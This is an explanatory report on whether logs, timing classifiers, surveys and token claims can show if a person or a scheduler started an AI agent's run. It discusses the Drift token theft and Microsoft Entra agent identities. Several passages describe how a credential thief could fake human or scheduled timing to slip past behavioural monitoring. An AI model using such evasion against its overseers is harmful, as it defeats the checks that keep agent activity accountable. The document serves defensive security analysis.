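These experiments bear on a claim in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards and gaps. The survey concludes that behaviour "cannot be used as an identity signal" because an agent given the same prompt twice may take materially different actions.

Variation between runs doesn't always prevent an agent from being identified by its behaviour. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested language models that vary in this way, and the classifier identified most of them far more often than chance. A single action is a poor clue because of this variation, but two agents can still have different habits over a hundred actions. In these experiments, the irregularity of a model's pauses also helped to identify it.

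Otsuka and colleagues are writing about authentication, however, and a narrower version of their claim holds up well there. Somebody who copies an agent also copies its behaviour. Kang and colleagues concede that their method will class two agents as one system if they share the same back end and way of making decisions. The triage agent's 02:00 and 14:37 runs share both. A fingerprint may show that the caller is the triage agent, but not which copy it is, who authorised it or what started it.

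The prompt could indirectly reveal what triggered a run. Lugoloobi and colleagues replaced the models' original instructions with a fixed browsing procedure, and the score of a classifier trained on the original behaviour fell from 0.917 to 0.443 on one set of shopping tasks. Instructions evidently change an agent's behaviour enough to affect a classifier. If the nightly job always uses the same stored prompt and the engineer types her own, their runs might differ measurably. But this difference would be evidence of which prompt was used, and only indirectly of what triggered the run. It would fail to distinguish the two whenever she pressed "Run now", because she would be sending the stored prompt.

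Behaviour is more promising for detecting an unfamiliar agent on a known credential. A thief who uses the stolen `svc-triage` secret from different software will probably not match the triage agent's tempo. But recognising an unknown agent is harder than choosing among known candidates. Lugoloobi and colleagues withheld one model at a time from a classifier, then tested whether it could flag that model as unknown. For most models, the detection score was above 0.60 (0.5 is chance). For one it was 0.38, meaning that the classifier classed that model as known more readily than it did the actual known models.

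### Pauses as a sign of attendance

When a person stays with a run, there may be gaps between its requests. The ticket system receives nothing during the minute an engineer spends reading the agent's summary and typing a follow-up question. Waiting for approval also leaves a gap. If the agent asks before closing a large customer's ticket and the close arrives twenty seconds later, someone was probably at the screen, whereas a six-hour gap means that probably nobody was there until around the time of the close.

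A gap can have other causes. In the experiment by Kang and colleagues, the ChatGPT agent sent its requests in short bursts with long gaps between them, and seven of its 30 runs took roughly 700 seconds, much longer than the rest. The researchers suggest that the agent was waiting for a confirmation or reasoning at length, which look the same from the website's side. A rate limit, a slow tool or a retry after an error can also produce a gap, and any of these can happen during an unattended run at night.

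A log without human-length pauses is also inconclusive, because it fits attended and unattended runs equally well. The engineer may be at her desk but let the agent approve its own steps, which removes the approval gaps, or she may watch a whole run without typing. The more companies automate approvals, the rarer these pauses will be.

An observer between the user and the agent could learn more than the ticket system can. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) considers someone who watches the encrypted traffic on that link. Encryption hides the text but leaves the size and timing of the messages visible, and the study reports that these alone are enough to differentiate agents' behaviours. This observer would see traffic when the engineer sent a new message. The ticket system records only what the agent does next, so the message would have to be inferred from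 a gap in the agent's activity.

### Starts that look like something else

The mixture model has two components, a timer and a person, and ordinary operations produce starts that fit neither neatly.

An operator may add a random delay so that many jobs don't start at the same second. If the delay can be anything up to an hour, the narrow peak at 02:00 becomes a plateau from 02:00 to 03:00. An analyst who knows about the delay can account for it in the model, but the model will then attribute to the timer anything the engineer starts in that hour, when previously this ambiguity covered only a few minutes. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that random delays between actions within browsing sessions badly hurt the performance of a classifier that hadn't been trained on them, and that retraining it on delayed sessions restored most of that performance. However, their delays were at most a few seconds.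 A delay spread over the full interval between runs would leave no peak to fit.

The model can also mistake automatic retries for human-initiated sessions. If the 02:00 run fails and the platform automatically retries at 02:15 and 02:45, both retries fall outside the peak, so the model will classify them as human-initiated with high confidence. Grouping retries with the original attempt would fix this, provided the log shows the failure.

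With "Run now", timing does better than the job's name or prompt, since a start at 15:20 correctly suggests a person.

Event-triggered runs are the hardest of these cases to distinguish from human sessions. An agent that starts when a customer's email arrives has no fixed period, and because customers mostly write during the day, its starts follow working hours, so it looks human by both tests. Price-Williams and colleagues suggest that if a stream of events has no periodic pattern, one might conclude that all of it is potentially the work of users. That was sensible for log-ons at a laboratory, but at a company whose agents respond to emails, alerts and code changes, it would misclassify a large amount of automation as human activity. The analyst could add a third component to the model, but its daily rhythm would overlap so heavily with the engineer's that timing alone would hardly separate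 them. Comparing the agent's start times with the arrival times of emails would work much better, if she can get the mail records.

### When most sessions are scheduled

Even a classifier that copes with all this can mislead when one kind of session is much more common than the other. Suppose a timer started 900 of 1,000 sessions on a shared credential and people started the other 100. A classifier that recognises 95 per cent of the human-initiated sessions and mislabels 5 per cent of the scheduled ones would label 140 sessions as human-initiated, but 45 of those would be scheduled.

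| Actual trigger | Labelled human | Labelled scheduled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Timer | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The classifier labels 950 of 1,000 sessions correctly. However, 45 of the 140 sessions it labels "human" (about 32 per cent) are scheduled. The "scheduled" label is much more reliable, with only five errors in 860 sessions.

As human use gets rarer, a larger share of "human" labels are wrong. If people started only 10 of the 1,000 sessions, the same classifier would label about 59 as human, and roughly 84 per cent of those labels would be wrong. To reduce that error to 1 per cent in the original example, the classifier could mislabel only about one scheduled session in 940. Laboratory scores tend not to reflect this problem. Kang and colleagues collected 30 sessions for each agent, 30 for people and 30 for each crawler, and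 a score from such a balanced sample won't carry over to a service where nearly all sessions are automatic.

### Where a guess is good enough

An error rate of this size is tolerable when the result is a list for someone to review. Suppose an account registered to an employee starts an agent every 3,600 seconds, through the night and over the weekend, which hardly any person does. A periodicity test will pick that account out of thousands, and if it turns out to be harmless, an analyst has lost a few minutes. These methods are best at finding undeclared automation, because a strong short period is hard to explain any other way.

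Timing is also useful for checking labels that the platform has written. If sessions labelled "human" begin within a minute of 02:00 every night for a month, the most likely explanation is a scheduler that starts the agent through the route meant for people, as OpenShift's documentation advises for now. Conversely, a session labelled "scheduled" at 14:37, when the scheduler has no job due, may be a late retry, a mislabelled "Run now" or someone using a stolen credential. Timing can't distinguish between these causes, but it can show that the label doesn't match the schedule, and the company can then check the scheduler's records.

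A risk policy that exempts sessions classified as human from some restriction would, in the example above, wrongly exempt 45 scheduled sessions along with 95 human ones. The classification would also have to be made early in the session, when it is least reliable. The average score of Lugoloobi and colleagues' classifier was 0.27 after ten events, 0.56 after fifty and 0.72 after a hundred. Kang and colleagues likewise found timing nearly useless over the first few requests. An agent that edits tickets could have changed a hundred of them before its behaviour gave much indication that it was an agent.

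The caller also controls most of the evidence. Kang and colleagues rate the effort of imitating human timing as moderate, since it requires artificial delays, and they leave tests against deliberate imitation to later work. Imitation is easier in the ticket system because there is no mouse or keyboard input to fake. Someone who steals the `svc-triage` secret can call at 02:00 to resemble the nightly job, or in the afternoon with a pause every few minutes to resemble the engineer, and so choose whichever label the policy treats more leniently.

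## What surveys and usage data say about current practice

How much this problem matters in practice depends on how many companies let different kinds of run share a credential, and on what fraction of those runs are scheduled. That fraction determines how often a classifier's "human" label is wrong. Surveys give a rough idea of how many companies share credentials this way. Model providers receive every request, but their published data doesn't include the fraction that are scheduled.

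### Which identities agents use

*The Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) has the most detailed survey figures. They come from an online survey of 228 IT and security professionals that the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, ran in January 2026. The Alliance asked which identity an agent typically uses when it acts. Respondents could choose several answers, so the shares add up to 174 per cent. The last column below applies each answer to the triage agent.

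| Identity the agent uses | Share of respondents | What the ticket system would record |
|---|---|---|
| An application or workload identity | 52% | The same application for both runs |
| A shared or generic service account | 43% | The same account for both runs, and perhaps for other software too |
| A dedicated identity for the agent | 36% | `svc-triage` for both runs |
| A human user's identity | 31% | A person's name, possibly the same one for both runs |
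| Unsure | 12% | Unknown |

The 43 per cent is not a good measure of the problem. Some of the agents behind it may run only on a schedule, in which case nobody needs to ask what started them. The triage agent's company does have the problem, but it would probably be among the 36 per cent, because nothing else uses `svc-triage`.

These figures are also shares of organisations, not of agents or runs. A company with ten agents could truthfully choose all four kinds of identity, and many respondents evidently chose more than one. If the respondents who were unsure chose nothing else, the others chose 1.8 answers each on average.

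Another question asked how an agent's access is typically determined, which is closer to what started a run but still concerns authority. Predefined rules or automation logic were chosen by 25 per cent of respondents, the permissions of the human requesting the action by 23 per cent, the agent's own permissions by 18 per cent, and a shared account by 11 per cent. The second answer applies only when a person has requested the action. But respondents apparently had to pick one answer, since the shares for all answers add up to slightly less than 100 per cent. A company whose nightly runs follow fixed rules and whose daytime runs use the engineer's permissions would have had to leave one of them out.

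### The 68 per cent in the headline

The Cloud Security Alliance announced the survey in a press release, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026). In the survey, 32 per cent of respondents said they could distinguish agents' actions from humans' "very clearly". The title refers to the other 68 per cent, which includes anyone who could distinguish them fairly well. Baron keeps the word "very" in the body of the report but drops it in the executive summary.

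The press release reports that 57 per cent of respondents had moderate or high confidence that their agents had clearly defined identities and suitably limited access. That figure combines the 17 per cent who were very confident with the 40 per cent who were moderately confident. If the Alliance had counted these answers the way it counted the 68 per cent, it would have reported that 83 per cent lacked confidence.

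Baron also reports that 69 per cent of respondents agreed they could trace an agent's actions back to "the underlying context or initiator". If everyone answered both questions, at least 37 per cent said they could trace agents' actions but couldn't very clearly distinguish them from people's. Both can be true, since an investigator can combine an unclear log with the records of the agent's host.

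Still, comparing 68 with 69 is misleading, because the first figure treats only the most emphatic answer as a yes, while the second includes 44 per cent who only "somewhat" agreed. Taking only the strongest answers, 32 per cent could distinguish agents from people and 25 per cent could trace what the agents did. "Context or initiator" is also loose enough that a respondent could agree if she could find only the job's name or the account's owner. The 69 per cent figure therefore probably overstates how many could find out whether a timer or a person started a given run.

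### Who paid and who answered

Aembit, which sells access management for agents and other software, paid for the survey and wrote the questions with the Alliance's analysts, who interpreted the results. The sponsor's influence is therefore most likely to appear in the choice and wording of the questions. Several asked respondents whether they agreed with a statement, for example that agents often receive more access than they need (74 per cent agreed) or that they create access pathways that are hard to monitor (79 per cent). People tend to agree with statements put to them, and these two describe problems that Aembit's product is meant to solve. But the same tendency would also raise the reassuring 69 per cent result.

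The question about identities is less exposed to this problem because it is factual and offers several alternatives. But respondents may not know the answer. A third were unsure how often their agents' credentials are changed, so some of those who named an identity may have been guessing.

The sampling is harder to assess because Baron describes the respondents as coming from organisations of various sizes and locations but does not explain how the Alliance recruited them. In a random sample of 228 people, the 43 per cent would have a margin of error of about six points either way, but that margin doesn't account for who chose to respond. People who volunteer for a survey on agent identity may work at companies that use more agents than most or manage them more carefully, and these two biases would push the results in different directions.

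The answers are also slightly inconsistent. Eighteen per cent of respondents said that their organisation used no AI agents, but only 15 per cent said that it used none in production, a figure that should be at least as high. The difference is about seven people and may only reflect different readings of the questions. The press release nevertheless uses the 15 per cent figure to claim that 85 per cent of organisations use agents in production, more than the 82 per cent that use agents at all.

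### Other counts

A few months earlier, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) ran a similar survey for Strata Identity, an identity-management software vendor that paid for the work and helped write the questions. It collected 285 responses in September and October 2025. Only 28 per cent of respondents said they could reliably trace agents' actions to a human or system across all environments. That is far below 69 per cent, but the question was stricter, and the result is close to the 25 per cent in Baron's survey who strongly agreed that they could trace actions. Respondents could still count a trace that ended at "a system", which for the triage agent could mean `svc-triage`.

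In the Strata survey, 44 per cent also said they used or planned to use static API keys for agents. A static key stays the same across runs until someone replaces it, so the key itself can't show which run used it. The question combined current use with plans, so the share using such keys at the time could be much lower.

Postman, which sells tools for building and testing APIs, surveyed a much larger group. Help Net Security's *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (2026) reports that about a third of companies give every agent its own identity. According to ITmedia's *AIエージェントが増えるのに「人間向けAPIのまま」では何が問題か*, a Japanese article on the same survey, 30.1 per cent of the 8,953 respondents let agents use the same credentials as any other API client, and another 39.7 per cent had not started work on credentials and identity for agents. Only 25.1 per cent of organisations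 had agents in production, so if these percentages have the same base, some of the 30.1 per cent must have been describing pilots or plans.

This is lower than the 43 per cent in Baron's survey, but the two figures measure different things. Postman's figure is about agents that share credentials with ordinary scripts and applications. At a company where agents do this, the log might not show that an agent made the call, let alone what started it.

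Two articles on Postman's results give the same figure for different findings. Help Net Security reports that 43.2 per cent of "API-first" companies, which design an API before the software around it, let agents share ordinary credentials, compared with 23.0 per cent of other companies. ITmedia gives 43.2 per cent as the share of fully API-first companies with agents in production, compared with 16.7 per cent. Both could be right by coincidence, or one article may have attached the number to the wrong finding. Until that is settled, the Help Net Security figure is weak evidence that better-organised companies share credentials more.

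The surveys also show no reliable trend. In Postman's *State of the API Report* (2025), 51 per cent of developers worried about unauthorised or excessive calls from agents. ITmedia reports that 45.5 per cent were concerned about unauthorised access in the new edition. But between the editions, the share of respondents from Asia-Pacific fell from 43 to 22 per cent, while the share from Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 20 to 43.8 per cent. That shift in who responded could easily account for a difference of a few points.

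Data from monitoring software doesn't depend on what survey respondents know. Nudge Security, which tracks the AI tools its customers use, found a median of seven agents among organisations that had any. Help Net Security reports in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026) that these agents often run on the access of the employee who set them up, or on a connection that a team shares, and the logs then show the employee's name. The article gives no figure for how often this happens, and Nudge's customers aren't a random sample of companies.

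Convenience is a likely reason for these habits. The US standards institute NIST says that giving an agent a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get a trial running.

### What Anthropic can see

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, through which other companies' software uses its Claude models. A tool call is a single action, such as running a piece of code or sending a message. The study used Claude to classify whether a person was involved in each call, based on the instructions and conversation that preceded it. Claude classified 73 per cent of calls as having a human in the loop in some way. The share was 87 per cent for the simplest tasks and 67 per cent for highly complex ones.

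Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. The researchers' checks found that Claude was nearly always right when it judged that no human was involved, but it sometimes reported a human where there was none. Many transcripts contain text by people who aren't steering the agent, which makes the judgement harder. Claude could easily make this mistake with the triage agent's 02:00 run, because customers wrote the tickets the agent reads. The other 27 per cent may include calls where Claude answered that it couldn't tell, so it isn't an exact count of calls without a person.

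Anthropic's measure also doesn't separate people who started a run from people who only approved a step in it. Because the researchers had no reliable way to link API requests into sessions, they could count calls but not runs, and the two counts can give very different results. Suppose that in one month the triage agent makes 400 changes in each of its 30 nightly runs, and the engineer makes 12 in each of six runs. Scheduled runs would then make up 83 per cent of the runs but more than 99 per cent of the changes. Anthropic acknowledges that sampling by call gives too much weight to deployments that make many calls in a row.

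Some scheduled work is still visible in the results. Claude rated each call's autonomy from 1 to 10, and the researchers grouped similar calls. Monitoring a system's health "during heartbeat checks" averaged 8.0, among the highest scores. Heartbeat checks are normally periodic, so a timer probably started most of these runs. Agents that triage customer service requests scored above 6. But the score reflects how independently an agent seems to act once it is running, so the 02:00 and 14:37 runs could easily receive the same score.

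Anthropic can link requests into sessions in Claude Code because it is the company's own product. The Claude Code part of the study covers only interactive sessions, as does a newer Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Both presumably leave out most runs that a timer starts, so they can't be used to calculate the ratio of scheduled to human-initiated sessions.

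Usage data gives some idea of how people attend a run. Users with fewer than 50 sessions auto-approve all of Claude Code's actions in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and this rises to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work between Claude's starting and stopping), compared with 5 per cent for new users. Many of them are evidently still watching after they stop approving each step. An analyst who identifies attended sessions by looking for approval pauses in a log would therefore miss a growing share of them as users gain experience.

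### The missing question

None of these survey findings compares scheduled and human-initiated runs of the same agent. Baron's respondents answered questions about agents and humans, and 45 per cent said clearer identity separation between the two would help them expand their use of agents safely. That wouldn't help the triage agent's company, which already separates the two.

Two factual survey questions would fill much of the gap: whether any agent at the company runs both on a schedule and at people's request, and whether both kinds of run use the same credential. A third could cover whether the systems that receive the calls record which kind of run made them. Without the first question, researchers can't distinguish companies that have solved the problem from companies that never had it.

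Anthropic and OpenAI could also publish how many runs their own scheduling features start, which their platforms presumably record. Those counts would leave out agents that companies start with cron and connect to a model through the public API. Like the ticket system, the provider receives those requests with no dependable sign of what started the run.

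## Reported cases in which one credential carried different kinds of use

Unlike survey figures, case reports show what happens when two kinds of use share one credential, sometimes with events timed to the second. They can establish that the two kinds of use get confused and what the consequences are, but not how often this happens. This is because companies mostly publish such reports after something has gone wrong for outsiders, and nobody keeps a list of the shared credentials that caused no trouble.

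Two cases from 2025 and 2026 have good first-hand documentation. The first is a token theft, and the second is a dispute at Anthropic over billing and capacity that involved no break-in. In both, one credential carried uses that the receiving company wanted to treat differently, though neither involves investigators mistaking a scheduled run for a person's session.

### The stolen Drift tokens

Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites so visitors can contact them. Its maker, Salesloft, lets customers connect it to Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records and support cases. The connection uses OAuth access tokens, along with refresh tokens for getting new access tokens when the old ones expire.

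According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder had access to the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens for its customers' connections. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in Google's report, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, that the intruder used the tokens on Salesforce from 8 August or earlier until at least 18 August. During those days, the chatbot's ordinary automated work and the intruder's queries both used Drift's credentials, and Salesforce accepted both because the tokens were valid.

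The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, while Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) mentions only "a small number of customers". Either way, all the victims trace back to one theft from one vendor, so the 700 can't be counted as independent failures.

### How investigators found the intruder's queries

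Salesforce reports that its security teams detected "unusual activity" in the app's connection but doesn't explain what was unusual. Salesloft reports detecting a security issue but doesn't explain how. The tests that investigators then gave to customers are public and rely on three kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | The intruder on Drift's credentials | The triage agent's two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Source address | Rented cloud servers and Tor, instead of Drift's own addresses | Same server |
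| Client name | Names such as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0" | Same program |
| Queries | Counts of whole record types, then a bulk export of support cases | Same job |

The address was the best of these. Larsen and colleagues list 20 addresses that the intruder used, 18 of them exits from Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Such a list covers only addresses that investigators have already seen. Salesloft had a stronger rule. Genuine Drift traffic comes only from a published set of addresses, so Salesloft asked its partners to treat any successful connection with a Drift token from another address as suspect.

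Client names are weaker evidence because the caller chooses them. Two of the four names on Google's list are the defaults of common Python libraries, which many legitimate programs also use. A third, "Salesforce-CLI/1.0", refers to Salesforce's own command-line tool. A check of client names would have missed an intruder who copied the name Drift normally sends.

Larsen and colleagues report that, before extracting data, the intruder also ran queries to count the accounts, users and support cases in a customer's records, which a chatbot presumably has little reason to do. They advised customers to review everything the Drift connection user had done, along with the logs of executed queries. But Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, noted that Salesforce's detailed event logs are available only "if enabled", and Larsen and colleagues told customers to open a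 support case with Salesforce to obtain the intruder's specific queries.

The published indicators do not include time of day. At one victim, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, the intruder's activity in Salesforce began at 22:14 UTC and continued at various times over the following days, including 04:34 and 11:09. A chatbot that answers visitors around the clock would also leave entries at those hours.

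The tests that worked for investigators in the Drift case would not help a security team tell the triage agent's two runs apart in the ticket log, because the runs match on all three kinds of evidence.

### How long it took

Cloudflare (2025) published a timeline of what the intruder did in its Salesforce records:

| Date in August 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 | The intruder first logs in with a stolen credential |
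| 13 and 14 | The intruder explores the records and how the support system works |
| 16 | After more than two days of silence, the intruder counts the support cases |
| 17 | A bulk job exports the text of the cases in just over three minutes |
| 20 | Salesloft revokes the Drift connections of all its customers |
| 23 | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |

Cloudflare learned of the intrusion eleven days after it began and six days after the export. Across the campaign, at least twelve days passed between the first use of the tokens and their revocation.

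Reconstruction went faster once Cloudflare knew what to look for. It began its own full investigation on 25 August and published the timeline on 2 September. The intruder had deleted the export job 24 seconds after it finished, but Cloudflare rebuilt the attack from the remaining logs. The export, on the last day, came from a different provider than the earlier logins, which all came from one IP address at Amazon's cloud service. An analyst who searched only for that address would have found the intruder's exploration but not the theft.

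### What separate identities would have changed

Because Drift already had its own user and registered app in Salesforce, investigators could tell customers whose activity to review, and Cloudflare could disable the Drift account without disabling anyone else's. If Drift had used an employee's account or a general integration account, investigators would have had to separate the intruder's queries from those of the employee or other integrations, as well as from Drift's own.

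Dividing Drift's access further would have helped less. If Drift had used one principal for scheduled work and another for website visitors' requests, the intruder would probably have taken both sets of tokens, since the intruder took the tokens from the environment where Drift kept them. The division would have helped only if each principal had much narrower permissions, for example if neither could export support cases in bulk.

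The value of a trigger label would have depended on who checked it. The intruder would have presented the label automatically if it were part of a long-lived token. If Salesforce had refused any call that didn't match a run Drift had recently started, the intruder would have had to make calls that matched a live run, but adding that check would have been a much larger change than adding a field to a log.

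Restricting the tokens by IP address would have been simpler and would probably have blocked the queries. Drift's genuine traffic came from known addresses, so customers could in principle have refused its tokens from anywhere else. Cloudflare now recommends such restrictions for all connections of this kind. They would not have stopped queries sent from Drift's own servers, however, and this intruder had been inside Drift's cloud environment.

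### The cost of stopping one use

Because the chatbot and the intruder used the same authorisation, nobody could revoke it for only one of them. When Salesloft revoked the tokens on 20 August, every customer's administrator had to reconnect Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August Salesforce disabled the Drift connection, and later that day it disabled all of Salesloft's other integrations.

Salesloft reported no evidence of malicious activity in those other integrations, but its customers could not import records from Salesforce or log their sales activity there until the connection returned on 7 September. Drift went offline on 5 September and came back on 16 September, though not all of its outside connections were restored at first.

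Customers also had to deal with the contents of the stolen text. Cloudflare searched the exported cases and found 104 of its own API tokens, which its customers had pasted into support requests. It replaced all of them, although it had seen no suspicious use. It also disconnected every third-party integration from Salesforce and began replacing their secrets weekly.

Salesforce (2026) announced on 17 June that it had cut off another outside app, Klue, after unusual activity that may have exposed some customers' data through the app's connection. As with Drift, this stopped the app's legitimate use of the connection for customers as well as the suspicious use.

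### Anthropic's subscription credentials

In the second case, subscribers used their own accounts. Anthropic sells Claude subscriptions at a flat monthly price, with usage limits for each subscriber. A subscriber signs in once, and Claude Code stores an OAuth token for her account. She can use that sign-in for prompts she types herself, for `claude -p`, a command that runs a single prompt without a conversation, or for a program built with the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for writing agents. For a time it also worked with outside agent software such as the personal assistant OpenClaw.

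All these uses drew on one allowance, although their costs could differ greatly. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) attributes the difficulty to software's ability to consume computing resources far faster than people can. A flat price that covers someone who types for a few hours a day may not cover an agent that works all night.

Anthropic first excluded particular software. From 4 April 2026, subscribers could no longer use their plan's limits for "third-party harnesses including OpenClaw", according to an email quoted in TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026), though they could keep using these tools if they paid separately. Anthropic's stated reason was that the tools put an "outsized strain" on its systems. The restriction depended on whose software made the request. Subscribers could still use Claude Code, which is also an agent, so TechRadar's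 summary of the change as Claude being for humans and not agents is misleading.

Users objected to the cost and to the exclusion of open-source software. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) reports that some faced bills up to 50 times higher, and that OpenClaw's creator called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers. He had joined Anthropic's competitor OpenAI in February, which is a reason to read his criticism with care. In Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead*, an industry analyst who used OpenClaw every day put his metered cost at $25 to $50 a day, which would come to $750 to $1,500 over thirty days, though he describes himself as a demanding user.

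### A line drawn by software

In May Anthropic announced that it would let subscribers use outside agents again, but on a separate monthly credit. According to Zed, which makes a code editor that can run Claude Code, chat and Anthropic's own Claude Code program would draw on the ordinary subscription limits from 15 June. The Agent SDK, `claude -p` and third-party tools would draw on a credit of $20, $100 or $200 a month, depending on the plan. Once the credit ran out, subscribers would pay Anthropic's standard API rates.

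This division depends on the software used, not on what triggered the run, so it is not the same as a division between interactive and automated use, though it looks like one. The table applies it to five ways of starting Claude.

| Start | Trigger | Allowance under the June plan |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer types in Anthropic's own Claude Code program | Person | Subscription limits |
| She types to Claude Code inside Zed | Person | Separate credit |
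| She runs `claude -p` once by hand | Person | Separate credit |
| Cron runs `claude -p` every night | Timer | Separate credit |
| Claude Code's own scheduling feature starts a task | Timer | Presumably subscription limits |

Two of the three human-initiated sessions would have counted with the automated ones, and one of the two scheduled runs would probably have counted with the engineer's typing. (Zed doesn't discuss Claude Code's scheduled tasks, so the last row is an inference from its description of Anthropic's own tools.)

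For billing, such mismatches may be acceptable. Anthropic wanted to limit the load on its systems, and a person who gives an outside agent a huge job can cause more load than a small nightly task. A label showing whether a person or a schedule started the run would therefore have been a poor basis for the charge, and measuring consumption is more direct. A label could still have helped Anthropic plan capacity, because scheduled jobs, unlike interactive sessions, can often wait for a quiet hour. But if the label changed the price, a subscriber would have a motive to mark her nightly job as interactive. She controls the computer on which `claude -p` runs, so Anthropic would have little to check the label against.

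Axios reported that the announcement was badly received, and Anthropic never put the plan into effect. Anthropic paused the change on 15 June, the day it was due, in an update to *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*. Under the update, the SDK, `claude -p` and third-party apps would continue to draw from subscription limits. The update doesn't mention OpenClaw, so it is unclear how the pause fits with the April restriction.

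Anthropic's written rules rely on a looser distinction. *Legal and compliance* reserves subscription sign-in for "ordinary use" of Claude Code and the company's other applications, and tells developers who build products on Claude to use API keys. It also says the advertised limits on individual plans assume "ordinary, individual usage of Claude Code and the Agent SDK". Since the SDK exists to let programs run Claude, ordinary use evidently includes some automation. A subscriber who schedules one small job a night would have difficulty telling from this wording whether it counts as ordinary use.

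### A second credential

On 7 October 2026, about six months after the first restriction, Anthropic added monthly API credits to its Max, Ultra and Team plans. The credits cover the Agent SDK and `claude -p` when the subscriber runs them with an API key from a linked developer account. Running the same software while signed in with the plan still counts against the subscription limits. The cheaper Pro plan, which would have received $20 a month under the June arrangement, does not get the credits.

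The credential now determines which allowance a run of the SDK or `claude -p` uses, and Anthropic can check it without guessing the kind of use. The credential doesn't show whether a person or a timer started the run, since either can use the key or the subscription sign-in. But a subscriber can now use the key for her nightly job and keep the sign-in for her own work, which lets Anthropic count the two separately. She has a reason to do this, because the nightly job would no longer use up the limits she needs during the day.

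## Giving scheduled runs and user requests separate principals

The company that runs the triage agent can register one service principal for the scheduler and another for the software through which engineers start the agent, much like the split Anthropic now offers its subscribers. The 02:00 run and the 14:37 run then appear under different names in every log that records the caller's principal, so nobody has to infer which one was scheduled from start times or pauses. The ticket system's log already has a field for the principal.

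An investigator can rely on that name to identify the trigger only if scheduled runs and user requests always use different identities. Ordinary features such as a "Run now" button or a saved sign-in can let one use the other's credential. Microsoft documents its identity system for agents in enough detail to show how this happens.

### Three ways for an agent to get a token

Companies use Microsoft Entra to manage accounts and issue access tokens. Its Agent ID feature adds a kind of service principal for AI agents, called an agent identity. Microsoft advises against using a plain service principal such as `svc-triage` for an agent, because plain service principals have no accountable sponsor and no agent-specific log entries.

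An agent identity has no secret of its own. It is created from a blueprint, a template that holds a credential. Microsoft explains that the blueprint uses this credential to obtain tokens for all of its agent identities.

In the on-behalf-of flow, the agent acts for a user. According to Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows*, the engineer signs in to a client, such as a chat page, and the client passes her token to the agent. The blueprint presents its own credential to Entra and receives an intermediate token that names the agent identity. The agent identity then sends Entra both tokens. Entra issues a delegated token for the ticket system if the engineer's token is meant for this blueprint and the intermediate token names one of the blueprint's own agent identities. An agent can't open a sign-in page, so this flow can begin only when other software passes it a user's token.

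The autonomous flow involves no user. The blueprint obtains the same kind of intermediate token, and the agent identity exchanges it for an app-only token. An administrator must approve the agent's permissions beforehand.

The third flow is for systems that accept only users, such as mailboxes and Teams channels. For these, a company can create a user account for the agent. Microsoft gives the account no password or other credential and ties it to exactly one agent identity. One more exchange produces a delegated token whose user is the agent's account.

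### What the ticket system can read in the token

A token contains named values called claims. The resource server reads them to decide what the caller may do, and it can copy them into its log. This table shows the main claims Microsoft lists for each flow, applied to the triage agent.

| Claim | On behalf of the engineer | Autonomous | Agent's own user account |
|---|---|---|---|
| `idtyp`, the type of subject | user | app | user |
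| `oid`, the subject's ID | The engineer | The agent identity | The agent's user account |
| `azp` or `appid`, the caller | The agent identity | The agent identity | The agent identity |
| `xms_act_fct`, facts about the caller | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| `xms_sub_fct`, facts about the subject | No agent value listed | 11 | 13 |
| Permissions | Delegated, in `scp` | The agent's own, in `roles` | Delegated, in `scp` |

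The value 11 stands for an agent identity and 13 for an agent's user account. Either `xms` claim can hold several numbers in any order, so the ticket system should look for 11 in the list instead of comparing the whole value. For example, Microsoft's sample app-only token has "3 9 11" for the caller and "9 3 11" for the subject.

In the third flow, the `idtyp` claim is "user" although no human is involved, so a rule that takes "user" to mean a person would misclassify an agent with its own mailbox as human. Checking `xms_sub_fct` for the value 13 avoids this mistake.

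The claims in the table show who is calling and whose authority the call uses, but not what started the run. However, Microsoft's planning guide recommends the autonomous flow for scheduled tasks and the on-behalf-of flow for chat with a signed-in user. For an agent that synchronises data every night and also answers users' messages, the guide advises the developer to build both flows and choose a token according to the operation.

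A company that follows this advice can roughly separate scheduled runs from user requests under a single agent identity, because its nightly calls carry `idtyp` "app" and its chat calls carry "user". This is probably the easiest improvement for a company whose runs now all use one app-only credential. But matching token type to trigger is a convention for developers. Entra checks credentials and permissions when it issues a token, and neither depends on whether a schedule or a person started the process.

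### A person behind an app-only token

If the engineer presses "Run now" at 14:37, the job's process uses the autonomous flow, as it does every night. The ticket system receives a token with `idtyp` "app", the agent identity as both caller and subject, and 11 in both `xms` claims. Apart from its ID and timestamps, this token is identical to the one from 02:00.

The same happens if she starts the process from a command line on the agent's server. The exchange that produces the agent's token does not use her own sign-in.

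### A timer behind a delegated token

The opposite case needs more preparation because a timer can't sign in as the engineer. It can continue a delegation she began earlier if the agent has kept a refresh token. *Agent OAuth flows* allows refresh tokens for "asynchronous scenarios and background processes". That page is from the documentation for Microsoft's Chinese cloud, but Microsoft's general documentation also lists refresh tokens as a way for agents to do background work with a user's authority.

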